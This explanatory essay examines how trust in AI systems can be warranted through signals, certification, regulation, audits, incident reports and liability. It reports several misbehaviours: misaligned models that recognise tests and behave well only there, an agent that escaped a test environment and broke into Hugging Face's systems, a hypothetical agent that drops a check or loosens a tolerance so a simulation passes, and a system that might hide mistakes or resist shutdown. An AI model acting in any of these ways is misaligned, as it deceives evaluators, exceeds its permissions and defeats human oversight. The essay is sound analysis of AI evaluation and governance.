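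A second strict seal would raise confidence from 83% to 96%, but only if its certifier made its own checks. A second seal based only on reading the first certifier's report would add nothing.

### Trust that changes when the system does

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jacovi, Miller and colleagues call trust warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. They give the example of people who trust a system because its interface is polished. Companies with large budgets tend to have both better interfaces and better models. But if the model got worse, the interface would look just as good, and these people would go on trusting the system. Their trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the model is excellent and never fails them.

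By Bayes' rule, though, polish is evidence of a good system if good systems have it more often than bad ones, because its likelihood ratio is then above 1. Both views are right as long as developers don't react. Once they learn that polish wins trust, developers with bad models will add it too, and the ratio will fall towards 1. A cue that depends on the quality of the model itself is harder to copy.

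To test for warranted trust under this definition, researchers measure how much people trust a system, make the system better or worse, and measure trust again. The more trust changes, the more of it was warranted. In 2020, Jacovi and colleagues considered such testing underdeveloped and cited an experiment in which even data scientists formed unwarranted trust in a model.

Jones and colleagues' experiments with good and bad advice come close to this test. People followed good advice more than bad only when they learned the right answers. The feedback, rather than the model's manner, therefore made their trust warranted.

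Recent attempts to calibrate trust through the interface mostly concern accuracy. *I Don't Know*, for instance, presents a system that words its reply according to how well a retrieved text supports it. This could help a traveller spot an invented hotel, but it would help little if the assistant favours hotels that pay, since everything it writes about them may be correct. To test whether an interface calibrates trust in alignment, researchers would have to vary whether the assistant takes payments and see whether users trust it less when it does. An interface that displays "this hotel paid to appear here" would probably pass this test, but only if something outside the interface forces the company to include the line.

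### Cues that cost something

In *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, Liao and Sundar (2022) ask which cues a responsible developer should show. They require that the developer use the cue truthfully, that the cue reflect something that makes the system trustworthy, and that it lead the people who will see it to an accurate judgement.

The third condition is the hardest to meet, because a true and relevant cue can still mislead. Some people take the presence of an explanation as a sign that a system is capable, without considering what it says. Others are impressed by numbers. A novice may also think an AI system is good because it agrees with them, but agreement is a poor guide for someone who doesn't know the subject. Liao and Sundar suggest working with such habits where possible. First impressions last, so a developer could show the system's performance figures when people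 sign up. If an attractive design is likely to mislead, the developer could remind users that it came from a template.

None of this stops a developer who wants to deceive, so Liao and Sundar turn to the theory of costly signals, which Amotz Zahavi proposed for animals in 1975. A sick peacock can't easily carry a heavy tail, so the tail is good evidence of health. By analogy, they recommend that the industry favour "expensive" cues, such as thorough documentation, a long record of audits or certification by an established board. They admit that the expense could shut out small companies.

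But an expensive audit is informative only if it costs a dishonest company more than an honest one. Suppose a seal brings any travel assistant's maker $10 million in extra sales, and the audit for it costs $2 million. Honest and dishonest companies will both pay, and the audit will keep out only companies too small to afford it. Now suppose the auditor also compares thousands of bookings with the best hotels available. A dishonest company can then pass only by giving up the $15 million a year it earns by steering customers. The seal would cost it $17 million and bring in $10 million, so it goes without, while an honest company still pays $2 million.

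### Certification and the market for lemons

In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, the fullest recent case for such a seal, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) argue that AI is becoming what the economist George Akerlof called a "market for lemons", after the American slang for bad used cars. Buyers who can't tell good products from bad will pay only an average price for either, so good products may not be worth making.

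The seals described above show how this works. Suppose an aligned assistant is worth $100 a year to a customer, a misaligned one is worth $40, and an aligned one costs $80 a year to provide. With no seal, customers who know that half of assistants are aligned will pay $70, so the honest company loses $10 per customer. The lax seal raises the price to about $71, which is still below cost. The strict seal raises it to about $90, so the honest company profits if certification costs less than about $10 per customer.

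Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that openness can put honest companies at a disadvantage. A company that documents its system's weaknesses gives regulators, competitors and people who want to sue it evidence to use against it, while a rival that publishes nothing avoids that risk. Investors also struggle to tell the two apart. In a 2026 survey of 56 people in venture capital, 73% thought that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

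Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten existing instruments, from UNESCO's recommendations to companies' own toolkits. Most covered internal procedures well. They rated only one, the Swiss Digital Trust Label, as strong at giving the market a usable signal, with three rated as partial and six as offering nothing. None required evidence that a system benefits the people it affects.

They therefore propose a certificate with several tiers, awarded by a body with no ties to the industry. It would cover systems in use as well as models in a laboratory, and the higher tiers would require evidence of good results. It would be voluntary at first, but large customers could make it a condition of buying. SOC 2, an American standard for auditing data security, similarly became nearly compulsory without a law because business customers began to insist on it.

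The plan's first tier is weak because it would rely on evidence that many companies already produce, such as test results and risk registers. This makes the scheme affordable, but a company with a misaligned system has such evidence too, so the first tier could end up close to the lax seal. The tiers also draw on LEED, an American rating for green buildings, which lets a building make up for weakness in one area with strength in another. An AI system shouldn't be able to make up for working against its users by protecting their data well.

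Evidence of benefit doesn't show that a system is aligned either. The assistant that steers bookings might save most travellers hours of searching and leave them better off on average. It could legitimately earn a high tier and still cost a customer $80 whenever a sponsor pays.

A certificate also describes a system only as it was on the day of the check, and the developer can update the system the next day. Papakonstantinou and colleagues want continuous monitoring for this reason, and most people say that monitoring would make them more willing to trust AI. But monitoring is more expensive than a one-time check, and companies have more reason to resist it.

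### Acceptable risk is not trustworthiness

The European Union has tried to create trust by law. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) argue that the European Commission confused trustworthiness with acceptable risk in its 2021 proposal for the Act. Under the proposal, a high-risk system had to pass an assessment before it went on sale. If it passed, the Commission considered its remaining risks acceptable and treated it as trustworthy.

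A system's level of risk doesn't determine whether it deserves trust. The travel assistant endangers nobody, and a regulator might well find its risks acceptable, but travellers who trust it to find the best hotel are mistaken. A system that helps surgeons with a dangerous operation could be very risky and still deserve their trust.

Laux and colleagues also point out that the proposal left developers mostly in charge of deciding what is acceptable, and let them assess many high-risk systems themselves. Citizens, whose trust the law was meant to win, had no defined role. They think it futile to label a complex system "trustworthy" before anyone has used it, because trustworthiness has to be maintained over time. Their article concerns AI in public services, where people often can't choose another provider, so a wrong label does more harm there than on a gadget.

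Outside assessors wouldn't necessarily solve this. The proposal let developers choose and pay their assessor, which gives assessors a reason to be lenient so that they are hired again. Very large developers would have even more power over them. One lenient assessor could make every certificate less reliable. If a strict assessor passes 20% of misaligned systems and a lenient one passes 90%, every developer with a misaligned system will go to the lenient one. If the public can't tell their certificates apart, the chance that a certified system is aligned falls from 83% to 51%.

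*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* gives a more favourable reading. High-risk systems that conform to the Act carry the CE mark, which also appears on toys and kettles. On this reading, citizens can sensibly rely on the mark instead of assessing systems themselves, because regulators oversee the process behind it. The final Act also provides for monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents, which partly answers the objection that trustworthiness takes time to establish. But the mark is only as reliable as the checks behind it, and regulators have much less experience with how AI systems fail than with how kettles do.

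### Audits and incident reports

Three American states have passed laws that require large AI developers to produce safety evidence. The table draws on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and, for the Illinois audits, on *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

| Law | In force | Main evidence it requires |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, and incident reports within 15 days |
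| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Annual independent audits, starting in 2028 |

A published framework is the weakest of these signals, because a careless company can write a good one. It becomes more useful when someone checks whether the company follows it. Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of this every year, though the auditors, like Europe's assessors, will be tempted to please their clients.

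Incident reports differ because they come from real use, where a model has fewer chances to behave better than usual. They also collect information that no single user would have. Aviation and medicine have relied on compulsory reporting for decades, but much of the record in AI still comes from volunteers. The weakness is that developers report on themselves, and a 72-hour deadline doesn't help if the developer hasn't noticed the incident.

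California's law also protects whistleblowers, which may do more than its reporting deadline to make a clean record credible, because a company can keep its reports short more easily than it can keep every employee quiet. At Cruise, for example, more than 100 people knew by the morning after the crash that the company's car had dragged a pedestrian.

New York's law applies to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, and the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, less than 0.2% of any covered company's revenue. If a company expected to lose far more than that in customers' business by filing a true report, it would need some reason besides the fine to file it.

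### Whether anyone can verify alignment

Financial audits work because auditors know what correct accounts look like. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra doubts that anything comparable exists for the most serious AI risks. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to know whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests. In her view, talk of auditors "verifying" safety is premature because companies don't yet make claims precise enough to verify.

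Testing has a statistical limit even when the model isn't trying to beat the tests. If a model passes 10,000 tests without a fault, an auditor can be 95% confident that it goes wrong in fewer than about three cases in 10,000. At 100 million uses a day, that could still mean up to 30,000 faults daily. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Jacovi and colleagues make this a condition of trusting any test, and add that only a system that can keep to what it is trusted to do should be able to pass. A misaligned model that recognises tests and behaves well in them breaks both conditions. If aligned models pass 99% of the time and such a model passes 98% of the time, passing is almost no evidence that a model is aligned, however many questions the test contains.

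Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* is an example of the evidence a company can offer instead of proof. It makes several claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that severe misalignment running through a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. If one claim fails, others may hold. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

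METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm had been low in July. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on the success of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

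This is an odd basis for trust. In Mayer and colleagues' model, ability is a reason to trust someone, but here the reassurance comes from a lack of it. A bank might be calm about leaving a new clerk alone with the vault because the clerk can't open it, but that isn't evidence of the clerk's honesty, and the bank has no reason to stay calm on that basis once the clerk learns the combination. Models are improving quickly. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

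The review's value as evidence depends on whether METR would have disagreed if the risk had been high. One reason to think it would have is that in May, METR (2026) reviewed a section on the risks of automated research in Anthropic's February report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

There are also reasons for doubt. The October review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But Anthropic did redact most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could tell readers about the redactions and describe what kind of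 evidence was missing, but readers still have to rely on METR's account of what that evidence showed.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take back. By METR's own account, some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to step aside.

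Anthropic has since given METR better access. As Akinai Kanehiro (2026) reported in the Japanese outlet *Nihon Jiji Shimbun*, the company announced on 15 October that six METR staff would be able to use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team, and that it would have no veto over whether they published a risk analysis. This answers some of Gyges's complaints but not the one about authority, since Anthropic made the arrangement voluntarily. It also can't supply the method that Cotra finds missing, because the METR staff can see far more evidence but still have to decide what it proves.

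### Accountability where alignment is unproven

People trust airline pilots without verifying their character. They rely partly on the airline, the licensing authority and crash investigators. Perhaps AI systems could earn trust the same way, with institutions making up for what nobody can prove about the model.

In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, points out that a human operator knows a bad decision may end their career, and decides with that in mind. An AI agent has no career to lose, and although engineers may retrain it or shut it down if it does harm, the consequences fall on the people and companies around it. DeBardeleben imagines an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could get the run to finish by loosening a tolerance or dropping the check that revealed the problem,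 whereas a scientist tempted to do the same would worry about being found out.

DeBardeleben thinks giving AI systems something to lose could backfire, because a system that wanted to protect its own future might hide its mistakes or resist being shut down.

The usual answer is to hold the company responsible, as the law does for autopilots and medical devices. This can work even if no one has proved that the system is aligned. Suppose the travel assistant's maker earns $500,000 a year by steering customers to sponsored hotels. If auditors have a 50% chance of catching it each year and the fine is $2 million, steering loses the company $500,000 a year on average. A company that works this out will stop, whatever its values are, and its customers will have a reason to trust the assistant's recommendations.

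But they have that reason only if somebody actually does the auditing. Laux and colleagues stress that the mere possibility of holding a developer to account doesn't justify trust. Citizens who can't judge the evidence themselves have to trust the people who enforce the rules, so those people need to be trustworthy too.

Liability also acts on the agent only indirectly. In July 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark escaped from its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It took about 17,600 actions over several days without a human directing each step. DeBardeleben reads this as a failure of control more than of character, since the agent was still pursuing its assigned task, and people had chosen that task, weakened the model's refusals and built the barrier that failed. OpenAI was answerable for all of it, but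 that did not stop the agent from carrying out the attack.

The case for accountability is weakest when nobody can undo or pay for the harm. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a system with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is $10 million. It would have no financial reason to spend $100 million a year on removing the risk, even though that would prevent ten times as much expected damage. And if the damage includes many deaths, no payment could make up for them.

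DeBardeleben concludes that a system should have to earn more trust the more it can change and the harder those changes are to reverse. An assistant that only summarises logs needs little supervision. One that can alter a power grid needs checks before it acts, and the process that proposes an action shouldn't also approve it.

Those checks need to be independent to help much. If one reviewer catches 90% of dangerous actions and a second, unrelated reviewer catches 90% of the rest, 1% get through. A copy of the first reviewer would tend to miss the same actions, so about 10% would still get through. That might be tolerable for a holiday flat, where the owner can refund a guest, but even 1% may be far too many for a power grid. In that case, the only safe course is to withhold control of the grid until there is better evidence about what the system would do with it.
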